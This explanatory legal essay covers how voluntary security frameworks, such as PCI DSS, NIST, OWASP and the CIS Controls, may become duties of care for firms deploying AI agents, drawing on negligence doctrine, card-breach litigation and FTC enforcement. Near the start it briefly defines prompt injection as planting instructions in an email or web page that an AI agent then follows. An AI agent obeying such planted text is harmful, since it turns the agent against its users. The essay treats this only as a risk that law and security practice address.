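# How voluntary security frameworks for AI agents may become legal duties of care

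## How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Government agencies, trade associations and non-profit groups publish voluntary frameworks, which are sets of security measures for companies that hold data or run computer systems. These frameworks are not themselves legally binding, but over the past two decades courts, regulators and business partners in the United States have used some of them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Examples include the payment card industry's security standard and the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

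Public and private bodies are now writing similar frameworks for AI agents. An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that uses tools to act towards a goal with limited human supervision. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes agents that search the web, write code and pass subtasks to other AI systems. A characteristic danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the system follows them.

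American law treats an AI system as property, as Mukherjee and Chang explain, so a plaintiff cannot sue the agent itself and has to name the people or companies that built, configured or deployed it. Most such claims will probably rest at least partly on negligence. The Colorado Bar Association's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* says that using an AI tool does not change the basic legal analysis.

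### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Negligence belongs to tort law, under which people who suffer harm can claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused it. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards another person), that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

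The duty of care is distinct from the standard of care, though CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an open law textbook, notes that even courts sometimes confuse them. Whether a duty exists is a question of law, which the judge decides for whole classes of people and situations. The standard of care is the level of care that someone under the duty must meet. In an American trial, the jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty by falling below that standard. A judge who finds no duty can therefore end a case before any jury hears what the defendant did or failed to do.

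In most cases today, a defendant owes a duty if it could foresee that its conduct would harm the plaintiff. One exception is important for computer security. According to CALI, courts have consistently refused to recognise a duty to prevent purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. A company whose agent sends a client's funds to a fraudster may therefore escape liability, however careless its security was. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that courts should widen the duty where an AI model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. Ramakrishnan also wants some cases of plain malfunction to reach a jury without further evidence of breach, which would make security frameworks less important in those cases.

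A voluntary framework does little to show whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Duty depends on the relationship between the parties, the defendant's degree of control and the setting, as Och (2026) points out in *Negligence & AI*, and a list of security measures is not evidence of any of these. A framework is more useful for deciding breach, because it may contain what a jury needs to know: which risks people in the trade recognised, which precautions were available and what other firms did. Och expects courts to assemble the standard of care for AI from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, internal policies and expert testimony, since no single federal standard exists. The plaintiff must also prove causation, so the claim fails if the omitted measure would not have stopped the attack. Och thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs to prove in AI cases, because model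 outputs vary with the prompt, developers keep changing the models, and several people often act between the output and the harm.

### The T.J. Hooper and the rule on custom

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. By the next afternoon they were in a gale off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge with its cargo. The trial judge found the barges at fault because they leaked, but also the tugs, because they had no working radio receivers and so missed forecasts that should have led them to take shelter. Judge Learned Hand reviewed that finding for the federal appeals court in New York in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932).

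Other tugs heading north that day had received the morning forecast and sheltered behind the breakwater. The evening forecast was worse. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had radios, but these were private sets that the owner had neither supplied nor supervised, and they were out of order. If industry custom (what firms in a trade usually do) had fixed the standard of care, the owner would have had a good defence, because only one towing line equipped its tugs with receivers. Hand rejected that defence in a passage that Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces for economics students. Common practice is usually prudent practice, Hand wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required".

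The decision is narrower than its most famous lines. Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that even their universal disregard is no excuse, but the disregard of radio was not universal. By Hand's account, some tugs had sets, others did not, and there was no custom either way, so the court could simply say that the careful owners were right. Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a study aid, mentions trial testimony that radio use was almost universal, which is hard to reconcile with Hand's account. On either account, the court sided with one part of a trade against another. This narrower decision may be more useful for security frameworks than the famous lines, since a new framework typically has some adopters and many firms that have not yet adopted it.

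Earlier courts were divided. Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, describes one line of cases in which following business custom was a complete defence and another in which judges would not let the jury hear about custom at all. The modern rule, set out in section 13 of the third *Restatement of Torts*, lies between them. Compliance with custom is evidence that the defendant took care, and a departure from custom that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury may find otherwise in either case. The drafters reported that on this point "there is no minority rule". The Restatements are summaries of American law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, and they bind nobody until a court adopts them.

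Clarence Morris, whose article on custom shaped the Restatements, argued that departure from custom is in practice stronger evidence of negligence than compliance is of due care. If a defendant did less than its competitors, a jury can infer that a safer method was feasible, that a verdict for the plaintiff would not upset the whole trade, and that the defendant either failed to learn of the precaution or knew of it and did not use it. Compliance leaves open the possibility that the whole trade was careless.

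In medicine, unlike most fields, professional custom has traditionally set the standard of care, according to H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*. This deference to custom is weakening. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that in 2024 the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" test, under which custom informs the standard but does not determine it. Software developers have a weak claim to such deference because states do not license them as they license doctors.

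### From custom to written codes

For decades most American courts excluded written safety codes from evidence, even though a written code might seem better evidence than unwritten habit. In 1934 a federal appeals court refused to let a jury see the National Electrical Safety Code because, it reasoned, the code only recorded its compilers' opinions. Kritchevsky traces the change to the 1960s, when judges began to trust juries with more technical material. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964) the New Jersey Supreme Court admitted construction safety manuals because they expressed the agreed view of a large part of the industry rather than one author's opinion.

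Under the third Restatement, courts should treat a private standard or a government agency's recommendation as they treat custom, insofar as the evidence shows it to be equivalent to custom. Somebody therefore has to prove that firms actually follow it. That will be hard for a plaintiff who relies on a framework in its first year, when few firms have adopted it. The plaintiff may have to use the framework for a more limited purpose, such as proving that the danger was known and a remedy was available.

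### The Hand formula

If custom does not settle how much care is enough, courts need another way to decide. Hand offered one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), fifteen years after the tugs case. The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had rearranged its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Pumps on nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

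Hand answered with three variables. *P* is the probability that the harm occurs, *L* is the gravity of the loss if it does, and *B* is the burden of adequate precautions. The defendant has failed to take reasonable care if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss it guarded against, discounted by the chance of that loss. Hand put no figures into the formula and offered it only to bring the idea into relief. The burden need not be money, either. An attendant has to go ashore sometimes, and the barge, Hand wrote, "must not be the bargee's prison". Probability and loss change with circumstances: a storm or a crowded harbour raises them. In the same way an agent that can make bank transfers calls for more precaution than one that can only summarise public web pages.

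A published security measure can serve as evidence of either the danger or the burden of precaution in Hand's inequality. Its publication suggests that informed people thought the danger real, and its adoption by ordinary firms suggests that the burden is bearable. Hand also left open whether the barge's attendant had to be aboard at night, and allowed that the custom of the harbour might control the answer.

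### Six routes into law

The route that follows most directly from the tugs case is to use the standard as evidence of breach. The plaintiff's expert testifies that competent firms follow a certain framework and that the defendant left out a measure in it. The defendant may use the same text to show that it took care. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed 107 cases in which courts discussed industry standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive and non-compliance was rarely sufficient by itself. Much of the argument was about whether the jury should hear about the standard at all, which depended on whether it applied to this defendant and this risk and whether it existed at the relevant time. Hurwitz and Lu drew their sample from keyword searches of reported decisions and used ChatGPT to look for patterns in it,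 so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of dispute that arise than of how often each side wins. Its finding on compliance is consistent with a New Mexico jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, which describes compliance with industry standards or codes as evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive". Some states give compliance even less weight when the plaintiff sues over a defective product instead of careless conduct. Pennsylvania, for example, does not let a manufacturer defend a design by showing that it met industry standards.

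A voluntary text can also become a contract term. If a company promises to follow a framework and then doesn't, the other party can establish a breach without showing that the company acted unreasonably. The payment card standard works this way. A contract ordinarily gives rights only to the parties, so a customer whose card number is stolen usually cannot enforce the agreement between the shop and its bank. But contracts also lead many firms to adopt the same measures, and a later plaintiff needs that widespread adoption to prove a custom.

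Regulators can also give a voluntary standard practical force. Many laws require "reasonable security" without listing measures, so the agency enforcing them has to decide what the phrase means and may adopt a definition from a published framework. A company under investigation then has a strong motive to follow that framework, even though no judge has ruled on it. Private litigants can sometimes use official advice as well. In *Muncie Aviation v. Party Doll Fleet* (1975), which Kritchevsky discusses, a federal appeals court admitted Federal Aviation Administration advisory circulars on landing procedure. The circulars had no legal force, but pilots on both sides testified that pilots customarily followed them.

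A voluntary standard gains the most legal force when a legislature adopts its text. Violating a safety statute can itself establish breach, a rule called negligence per se. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the rule applies if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people to which the victim belongs. The defendant may plead an excuse, such as having taken reasonable care in trying to comply. A strong majority of states accept the doctrine, while about a dozen treat a violation only as some evidence of negligence. A private code can acquire the same force. In *Lutz Industries v. Dixie Home Stores* (1955), a case about a fire, the North Carolina Supreme Court held that violating the National Electrical Code was negligence per se, because the state's building code required compliance with it and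 the legislature had ratified the building code. A passing reference may not be enough. The Texas Supreme Court refused to give statutory status to an Army engineers' safety manual that only procurement regulations had adopted. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), one of the cases in Hurwitz and Lu's survey, industry standards were only evidence, while breach of a federal permit counted towards negligence per se.

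Breaking a statute can expose a company to liability, but obeying it does not guarantee protection, because a jury may still find that a careful firm would have done more. Legislatures that want to reward compliance therefore have to say so in law. Some have created safe harbours, which protect a firm from some or all liability if it followed a named framework. Several US states have built theirs around the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. A rebuttable presumption gives weaker protection, since the court concludes that care was reasonable, or a product sound, only if the other side fails to disprove it. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2021 Texas case against Toyota in which the plaintiffs overcame such a presumption. In the European Union, firms that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard with official recognition, are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act, but this presumption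 does not settle a claim for compensation.

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force when a firm claims to follow it. Customers and government buyers often ask for an attestation, a formal statement by the firm or an auditor that given measures are in place. If the firm's practice does not match the statement, the firm may be liable for deception or breach of warranty. Och warns that plaintiffs may also present a public commitment to best practice as a duty that the company imposed on itself. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts make this difficult, typically requiring proof that somebody relied on the promise or that it increased the risk. Och advises companies to write policies that they really carry out.

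Insurance gets the least publicity of the six mechanisms. An insurer can make certain security measures a condition of cover, or charge more to firms that lack them, and a firm that misdescribes its security on the application may be unable to collect on its policy after an attack. Firms therefore adopt the measures to keep their cover, whether or not a court has considered them. Hurwitz and Lu count insurers among the groups that historically turned good practice into settled standards, often over decades. They found no mature body of insurers or certifiers for AI yet, although governments and industry were already pressing for the standards.

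## The payment card standard: from private contract to courts and statutes

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for every organisation that stores, processes or handles payment card data. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB wrote it together and created the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. It grew out of a programme Visa began in 2001, which became part of the joint standard in 2004 (Graves, *Minnesota's PCI Law*, 2008).

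The card companies needed such rules because the business that holds card data does not bear most of the cost when it is stolen. When thieves copy card numbers from a shop's computers, the banks that issued the cards refund the fraudulent purchases and replace the cards. Without such rules, the shop has little reason to spend money on preventing theft. Graves makes the same point about large databases of personal information.

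The standard has twelve main requirements, with detailed rules under each. Finextra's *Does Merrick have a case against Savvis* quotes the third, "Protect stored cardholder data", and the ninth, "Restrict physical access to cardholder data". The version that Graves studied prescribed methods of encryption and firewall settings, barred software developers from live databases, and required a yearly penetration test, in which testers try to break into the system. A rule that comes up repeatedly in the lawsuits forbids anyone to keep the full contents of the card's magnetic stripe, its security code or its PIN data once the bank has approved a purchase, even in encrypted form. The reason is that a thief who has this data can duplicate the card.

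Federal rules for banks, by contrast, asked for "appropriate" safeguards against foreseeable risks. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness would much rather cite a firm rule against storing magnetic-stripe data than argue about which safeguards were appropriate.

### The chain of contracts

Two banks take part in an ordinary Visa or Mastercard purchase. The issuer gave the customer the card, and the acquirer processes payments for the merchant. Both have contracts with the card network, and the acquirer also has one with the merchant, but the issuer usually does not. The network requires the acquirer to follow PCI DSS, the acquirer requires the same of the merchant, and the merchant must require it of any contractor that handles card data for it. InfoLawGroup's *The Legal Implications, Risks and Problems of the PCI Data Security Standard* calls this series of contracts the "PCI Contract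 Chain".

After a breach, the network charges the acquirer, which usually recovers the money from the merchant. (The industry calls these charges assessments, a word it also uses for security audits.) Graves reports that after card data was stolen from BJ's Wholesale Club, a warehouse retailer, Visa made the retailer's acquirer, Fifth Third Bank, pay more than $870,000 to card issuers and $555,000 in fines that the issuers did not receive. Visa's rules let it shift fraud losses in this way, but not operational costs such as replacing cards. The rules also gave Visa sole control over disputes between the banks.

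The standard had no court or regulator to settle what it meant. A writer at InfoLawGroup asked the Council whether a merchant could satisfy the rule on contractors with a letter from the contractor promising to comply at a future date. The Council declined to answer and referred the question to the card companies. Three of them did not reply. American Express left the matter to each merchant's own assessor, and Visa gave a partial answer that probably bound nobody. A merchant could reasonably accept such a letter and then, after a breach, face a plaintiff who argued that it was not enough.

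The contracts changed merchants' behaviour, but slowly. Visa banned the storage of magnetic-stripe data in 1993, and in July 2007 it announced that 96 per cent of its large merchants had stopped storing it, but that figure covered only one requirement. Graves cites an estimate from the same year that only 19 per cent of small merchants complied with the standard.

### Why the first lawsuits failed

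Issuers that wanted more than the networks' rules gave them went to court. The Pennsylvania State Employees Credit Union replaced more than 20,000 cards after the BJ's theft and sued both BJ's and Fifth Third for the cost. A federal court dismissed its negligence claim under the economic loss doctrine, which bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. One justification for the doctrine is that businesses can allocate financial risk by contract, and an issuing bank has already agreed with the card network on who pays for what. The credit union also argued, unsuccessfully, that it could enforce the contract between Visa and Fifth Third because that contract existed partly for issuers' benefit.

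In 2008 a federal appeals court heard a similar claim by another issuer, Sovereign Bank. It agreed that the economic loss doctrine barred the negligence claim but allowed the contract argument to continue. InfoLawGroup's *The New Path to PCI Liability* (2008) treated this result as a significant expansion of the risk. Courts still apply the doctrine. Orrick's *Ohio district court narrows merchants' claims against bank and payment processor* (2025) reports that a federal judge relied on it to dismiss negligence claims in a dispute over card-processing fees that involved no data breach.

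The litigation against TJX, a retailer that lost millions of card numbers, shows how the standard could have worked as evidence if the economic loss doctrine had not blocked the banks' negligence claim. The banks' expert criticised TJX's security using reports from the company's own auditors, who had found that it met only three of the twelve requirements. The expert also linked specific failures, including the storage of stripe data, to the rules they broke. Written standards are ordinarily used this way to prove breach of duty, and the evidence looks strong. TJX agreed to a $41 million settlement, according to InfoLawGroup. But the negligence claim failed under the doctrine, according to a list of precedents in Midpage's *In re Target Corp. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2014), so no jury weighed the audit reports.

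### Five states and five approaches

Minnesota's legislature responded to the BJ's decisions with the Plastic Card Security Act, passed in May 2007. The Act made one PCI DSS rule law by barring businesses from keeping the security code, PIN data or full stripe data after a bank has approved the transaction, or for more than 48 hours after approval for debit purchases with a PIN. If a business breaks this rule and then suffers a breach, card issuers can recover their costs from it, including the cost of new cards, closed accounts, customer notices and fraud refunds, less whatever the card network has already paid them. This is the claim that the Pennsylvania credit union lacked. The Act gives consumers no claim. An early draft would have let "any person injured by a violation" sue, but a committee of the state's House of Representatives limited the remedy to financial institutions.

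Turning even one technical rule into a statute caused difficulties. The Act's definition of a breach refers to another Minnesota law that covers only unencrypted data, so Graves thinks a merchant might escape liability by encrypting stripe data that PCI DSS forbids it to keep at all. A merchant could also satisfy its PCI DSS assessor and still violate the Act, because PCI DSS allows "compensating controls", meaning other protections in place of a required one.

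Texas legislators had considered a simpler bill that required compliance with PCI DSS itself. Graves was glad that it died in committee, because any later changes the Council made to the standard would have become Texas law without a vote. In California, both houses passed AB 779, which went further than Minnesota's Act. Besides banning the storage of stripe data and security codes, it would have required policies for keeping and deleting payment data, encryption when the data crossed public networks, and access only for staff whose jobs required it. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it in October 2007, partly on the grounds that the market had already assigned these responsibilities and that a statute might later conflict with the industry's own standard.

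Nevada adopted the approach that Graves had criticised in Texas. Under a 2009 law, a business that accepts payment cards in the state must comply with the current version of PCI DSS, so the legal duty changes whenever the Council revises the text. In return, the law gives compliant businesses a safe harbour from damages for a breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Washington's 2010 law makes large merchants and card processors liable to issuers for the cost of replacing cards if their failure to take reasonable care caused a breach. It does not require them to follow the standard, but it exempts firms that had encrypted the data or that an assessor had certified as compliant within the previous year.

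These statutes differ most in how far compliance protects the firm from liability. A Minnesota merchant that follows PCI DSS will normally avoid breaking the Act, but it is not immune from an ordinary negligence claim. In Nevada, compliance is a defence to damages claims in general. In Washington, a certificate of compliance defeats the issuers' claim under that state's statute, even if the firm's security was no longer adequate on the day of the attack.

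### Target and the banks

In December 2013 the retailer Target announced that hackers had spent more than three weeks stealing card information from its systems, affecting about 110 million customers. Issuing banks sued in federal court in Minnesota, where Target has its headquarters. They alleged negligence, a violation of the Plastic Card Security Act, negligence per se based on that violation, and a failure to disclose weaknesses in Target's security. Judge Paul Magnuson ruled on Target's motion to dismiss the case, *In re: Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2014).

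Target's main defence was that it owed the banks no duty. Minnesota law does not require anyone to protect others from criminals unless they have a special relationship, which the state's courts rarely recognise. Judge Magnuson agreed that the exception was narrow but found that the banks did not need it. They had alleged that Target itself created the danger by switching off a security feature that would have stopped the theft and by ignoring warnings as the attack began. If so, this was an ordinary negligence case, because Target's own conduct had put foreseeable victims at risk.

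Magnuson then considered whether to recognise a duty on those facts. Minnesota courts look at how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, the moral blame involved, the policy of preventing future harm and the burden that a duty would impose. On policy, the judge pointed to the Plastic Card Security Act as the legislature's endorsement of a duty to safeguard card data. On burden, Magnuson replied to Target's "dire warnings" that the parties to card transactions had voluntarily accepted similar duties towards one another, and cited the Visa and Mastercard rules on claims after a breach. The private rules helped to establish that a duty existed, which a list of security measures can rarely do, because they also described how the parties to a card payment had agreed to treat one another.

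According to Midpage's (2014) summary of the ruling, the claims under the Act and for negligence per se also survived. Target had argued that the Act covered only transactions in Minnesota, and that the hackers had taken the data as customers swiped their cards, so unlawful storage had caused no harm. Magnuson held that the Act applied to any company doing business in the state. The banks had also alleged that the hackers took data stored on Target's servers, which was enough for the claims to proceed at this stage. In effect, a rule that Visa had written for its members in the 1990s could now establish breach in a negligence case, but only because a legislature had copied it into a statute. The claim about undisclosed weaknesses failed because the banks had not alleged that they relied on anything Target said.

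On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Magnuson therefore did not find that Target had been careless. Target had not disputed causation or damages at that stage, and Magnuson did not address the economic loss doctrine in his reasoning on negligence. Quarles' *Federal Court Finds Retailer May Owe Banks a Duty* doubted whether courts in other states would recognise the same duty without a statute as favourable to banks as Minnesota's.

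The ruling gave the banks bargaining power. Target first tried to settle through Mastercard's recovery process, under which issuers would take a payment and give up their legal claims. Target (2015) defended this arrangement in a brief, noting that TJX and the payment processor Heartland had settled with the networks in the same way. Mintz reported that the banks' lawyers objected that issuers already had a contractual right to use the process and that Target could not make them give up a lawsuit to use it. The court let the case proceed as a class action in September 2015, and that December Target agreed to pay about $39 million. Home Depot later reached a similar settlement. A lawyer quoted in Law360's *Home Depot Deal May Spur Banks to Sue Data Breach Targets* said that large issuers tended to use the networks' process while smaller ones joined the class actions.

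### Wawa and the limits in the card rules

A later case arose in Pennsylvania, which has no statute like Minnesota's and where the BJ's plaintiffs had lost. Credit unions sued the convenience store chain Wawa after a theft of card data, arguing that a company that chooses to accept cards takes on a common-law duty to protect the data it collects. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had held in *Dittman v. UPMC*, a case about stolen employee records, that a plaintiff can recover purely financial loss in negligence if the duty exists independently of any contract. In May 2021 the federal judge in the Wawa case accepted that *Dittman* supported the credit unions. According to National Law Review's *Payment Card Rules v. PCI DSS*, the judge found a plausible negligence claim tied to PCI DSS and declined to follow the broader versions of the economic loss doctrine in Illinois and Missouri.

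Wawa also argued that the credit unions had bargained away the right to sue for more than the card networks' rules allowed. They had joined the Visa and Mastercard systems on terms that set out what issuers could recover after a breach, and Wawa contended that those terms were exclusive. The judge acknowledged that this argument might decide the whole case but left it unresolved. Magnuson had treated much the same rules as evidence that the parties accepted duties to one another, whereas Wawa presented them as the limit of those duties. Whether Wawa's argument succeeds probably depends on the wording of the rules and on whether a court regards the common-law duty as separate from them.

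The credit unions also claimed negligence per se under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The judge postponed a decision but was doubtful, because the plaintiffs would have to show that Congress meant the section to protect them individually as well as the public. The banks suing Target had an easier task because Minnesota's Act names financial institutions as the parties entitled to recover.

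Wawa and Target, like most of the important decisions about PCI DSS, were rulings on motions to dismiss. These decisions establish that an issuer can sometimes sue, but they offer little guidance on how much weight a jury would give to a missed requirement or what a merchant could prove in reply.

### Merrick Bank v. Savvis

One case tested whether a security auditor owes a duty to the banks that rely on its report. Merrick Bank was the acquirer for about 125,000 merchants. In January 2004 it agreed to use CardSystems Solutions to process their payments, on condition that CardSystems was first certified under Visa's programme, the forerunner of PCI DSS. CardSystems hired Savvis to do the audit. In June 2004 Savvis reported that CardSystems followed industry best practice and recommended that Visa list it as fully compliant. Visa did so, and Merrick let CardSystems start work.

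In May 2005 CardSystems disclosed that hackers had broken in. Investigators estimated that the thieves might have obtained 40 million card numbers. They also concluded that CardSystems had stored unencrypted card data for more than five years, including the period of the audit, and that its firewalls were inadequate. Merrick put its losses at $16 million and sued Savvis in 2008 for negligence and negligent misrepresentation. A judge in Missouri refused to dismiss the suit and then moved it to Arizona, as Digital Transactions reported.

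The dispute in Arizona was about who may rely on an audit. Arizona courts follow the second *Restatement of Torts*, under which someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable only to the people it was meant to guide, or to a limited group the supplier knew the client would pass it to. The supplier is not liable to others merely because they might foreseeably read it. The same court had already held that Savvis owed nothing to Cumis, which insured credit unions that had issued some of the stolen cards, because those credit unions were no different from thousands of other participants in the card system. Savvis said that Merrick was in the same position, and noted that it had stamped every page of the report confidential and not for redistribution.

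Judge Cindy Jorgenson disagreed in *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (Jorgenson, 2010). Merrick had alleged that it belonged to a small group of banks (seven, according to its lawyers) that would not deal with CardSystems without this certificate, and that Savvis intended the report to influence their decision. This matters for any attestation because an auditor may owe a duty only to the few customers who make a contract conditional on its report, and not to the many more who lose money when the report is wrong.

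Jorgenson's order only let the suit continue. In its annual report for 2010, Savvis (2011) did not name the case and expected no pending litigation to have a material effect on its finances. No court appears to have published a decision on whether Savvis was careless, so the parties probably settled privately or Merrick dropped the claim. The case therefore did not test the larger prediction in the Hunton Privacy Blog that security auditors might become liable for bad audits, as accountants are.

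### What a certificate was worth after a breach

CardSystems got little protection from its certificate. Visa ended its contract, and the company went bankrupt. It also settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed to protect consumers' data, as Finextra's *Savvis faces bank lawsuit over CardSystems data breach* describes. Merrick, which had insisted on the certificate before hiring CardSystems, still had to reimburse the card networks.

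Visa also listed Heartland as compliant before hackers broke into its systems in 2008. By the end of 2010, Heartland had settled with all the card brands and with a class of cardholders. Card issuers that had not settled continued to sue. In 2013, a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law held that the economic loss doctrine did not bar their negligence claim at the outset. The Council responded to criticism of its auditors by promising closer oversight, to "make sure no one is rubber-stamping something".

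Target's chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, said after the 2013 theft that the company had held a PCI certificate since that September. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security firm that, according to PYMNTS, they accused of giving Target "a clean bill of health". *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave* (Larose, 2014) reports that they withdrew within days because of an erroneous allegation against Trustwave, so the lawsuits are poor evidence about who certified Target or how well. In the main case, the negligence claim went forward despite the certificate, which Magnuson's reasons on duty and breach did not mention. Target could have shown the certificate to a jury as evidence of reasonable care. The banks would have answered that an audit in September could not excuse switching off a security feature or ignoring alarms in the weeks that followed.

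A certificate can also be challenged after a breach, because investigators may conclude, as they did at CardSystems, that the firm never met the standard. Washington's legislators addressed this problem by providing that, for the purposes of their safe harbour, nobody can revoke a firm's annual assessment once a breach has happened.

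## The OWASP web list and the CIS Controls: how regulators took up private lists

The OWASP Top 10 and the CIS Controls are private security lists that gained legal weight mainly because regulators had to decide what "reasonable" security meant and needed published texts to cite. Neither was written as law, and neither is backed by a chain of contracts like the one that requires merchants to follow PCI DSS.

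### A list of flaws and a list of defences

The OWASP Top 10 ranks the most serious kinds of flaw in web applications, the software that runs websites. Volunteers at the non-profit Open Web Application Security Project compile it. They first published it in 2003 and usually revise it every three or four years, according to The SSL Store. PCI DSS pointed software developers to OWASP's guidance.

SQL injection is the best-known flaw on the list. Many websites keep customer records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. A badly written site pastes whatever a visitor types, such as an order number, into the command. An attacker can type a piece of SQL instead and change the command so that the database returns every customer's record. Programmers have long been able to prevent this with little work by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database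 separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

Injection flaws ranked first in 2017 and third in 2021, according to SitePoint's *OWASP Security Vulnerabilities*, and fifth in the 2025 edition, as listed in Secure Code Warrior's *The No-BS Guide to Defending Your Applications*. The lower rank does not make the flaw more excusable, since it is as easy to fix as before. OWASP describes the Top 10 as mainly a way to raise awareness, and it publishes a separate, longer standard for firms that need requirements to test against. Some Top 10 entries are very broad. "Insecure design", fourth in 2021, names a kind of failure but no particular step for a developer to take.

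The non-profit Center for Internet Security maintains the CIS Controls, a prioritised list of defences formerly called the SANS Top 20, after a security training institute. The list begins with inventories of hardware and software, because a firm cannot protect what it does not know it has, and then covers measures such as secure configuration, malware defences and incident response. In 2016 it had 20 controls, divided into more than 100 sub-controls. The current version has 18 and sorts its measures into three groups, so that a small firm can start with the basic ones.

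### The FTC and well-known flaws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security under section 5, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The credit unions tried to use the same ban against Wawa. Section 5 lists no security measures, so the FTC has developed its position case by case.

One of the FTC's earliest data security cases was against the clothing company Guess. In February 2002 a visitor to Guess's website used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers. Guess had told customers that it kept their details encrypted at all times, and the FTC charged it with deception. In its 2003 complaint, the FTC alleged that experts had been warning about such attacks since at least 1997 and that simple defences were publicly available, some of them free. Guess settled and agreed to set up a security programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years.

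The FTC did not need the OWASP list to make this argument, and the attack came before OWASP published one. But a list of common flaws is convenient evidence for both parts of the argument, that the danger was known and that the remedy was cheap. A plaintiff needs to show the same two things under Hand's formula.

A deception charge requires a promise by the company. In its 2005 case against BJ's Wholesale Club, the retailer that the Pennsylvania credit union had sued, the FTC alleged that poor security was an unfair practice even without a promise. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. BJ's had kept card data for up to 30 days after a sale. The FTC's *Start with Security* (2023), a guide drawn from the agency's cases, mentions that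 this broke bank rules, but the FTC charged that keeping the data without a business need created an unreasonable risk.

By August 2023 the FTC had announced more than 80 data security actions, and in more than a dozen it alleged that a business had failed to check its software for well-known flaws. In one case, attackers had used SQL injection to obtain data including Social Security numbers from the website CafePress. The FTC wrote that the company could have avoided the risk by testing for commonly known flaws "like those identified by the Open Web Application Security Project". The FTC similarly pointed out that Fandango and Credit Karma had switched off a check that protects data travelling between a phone and a server, although Apple and Google explicitly warned developers against doing so in their guidelines.

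The agency has been more lenient about new attacks. Thieves tampered with the devices that Dollar Tree customers used to enter their PINs, and FTC staff closed their investigation partly because this kind of attack was then new. The guide adds that such attacks are now common and that businesses should take reasonable steps against them. A company that suffered the same theft today would find it hard to argue that the attack was new. One way to show that an attack is no longer new is to point to a widely read list that includes it.

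Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements, as the guide acknowledges, with no finding by a court. They are good evidence of what the FTC considers unreasonable, but weaker evidence of what a judge would. The FTC cited OWASP's list only as an example of what a competent firm would test for, and did not treat a missed item as a violation in itself.

### Wyndham and fair notice

The hotel company Wyndham at first refused to settle with the FTC. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking payment card data from more than 619,000 customers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Wyndham had stored card data in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and lacked needed firewalls. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice that its security might be illegal, because the FTC had never published rules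 on what section 5 required.

A federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this defence in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). A company can insist on knowing an agency's interpretation of a law with "ascertainable certainty" only when the court will defer to the agency. Wyndham had argued that the court should interpret section 5 for itself, so the judges held that the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. Companies could tell from the statute that a court would weigh costs and benefits, including the probability and size of the harm to consumers and the cost of stronger security. This test is close to Hand's inequality. After the second break-in, at the latest, Wyndham should have seen that a court might find its security inadequate.

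The court also considered what Wyndham could have read beforehand. A 2007 FTC guide for businesses had advised against many of the alleged practices, though it did not say that the law required any particular measure. The FTC had also published complaints against other companies with similar failings, which the judges thought useful as notice. They found the settlement orders of little help because the companies had admitted no liability. Published advice with no legal force can therefore help defeat a company's claim that it lacked notice. An independent list such as OWASP's could probably serve the same purpose, although the court relied on the agency's own publications.

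As in the Target case, the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss and did not find that Wyndham had broken the law. Wyndham settled in December 2015. In the settlement order, the FTC used a private standard, PCI DSS, to specify what a general duty required. The order required yearly audits of Wyndham's card data security against PCI DSS, and a successful certification would count as compliance with the order's main security requirement.

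### LabMD and the need for specific orders

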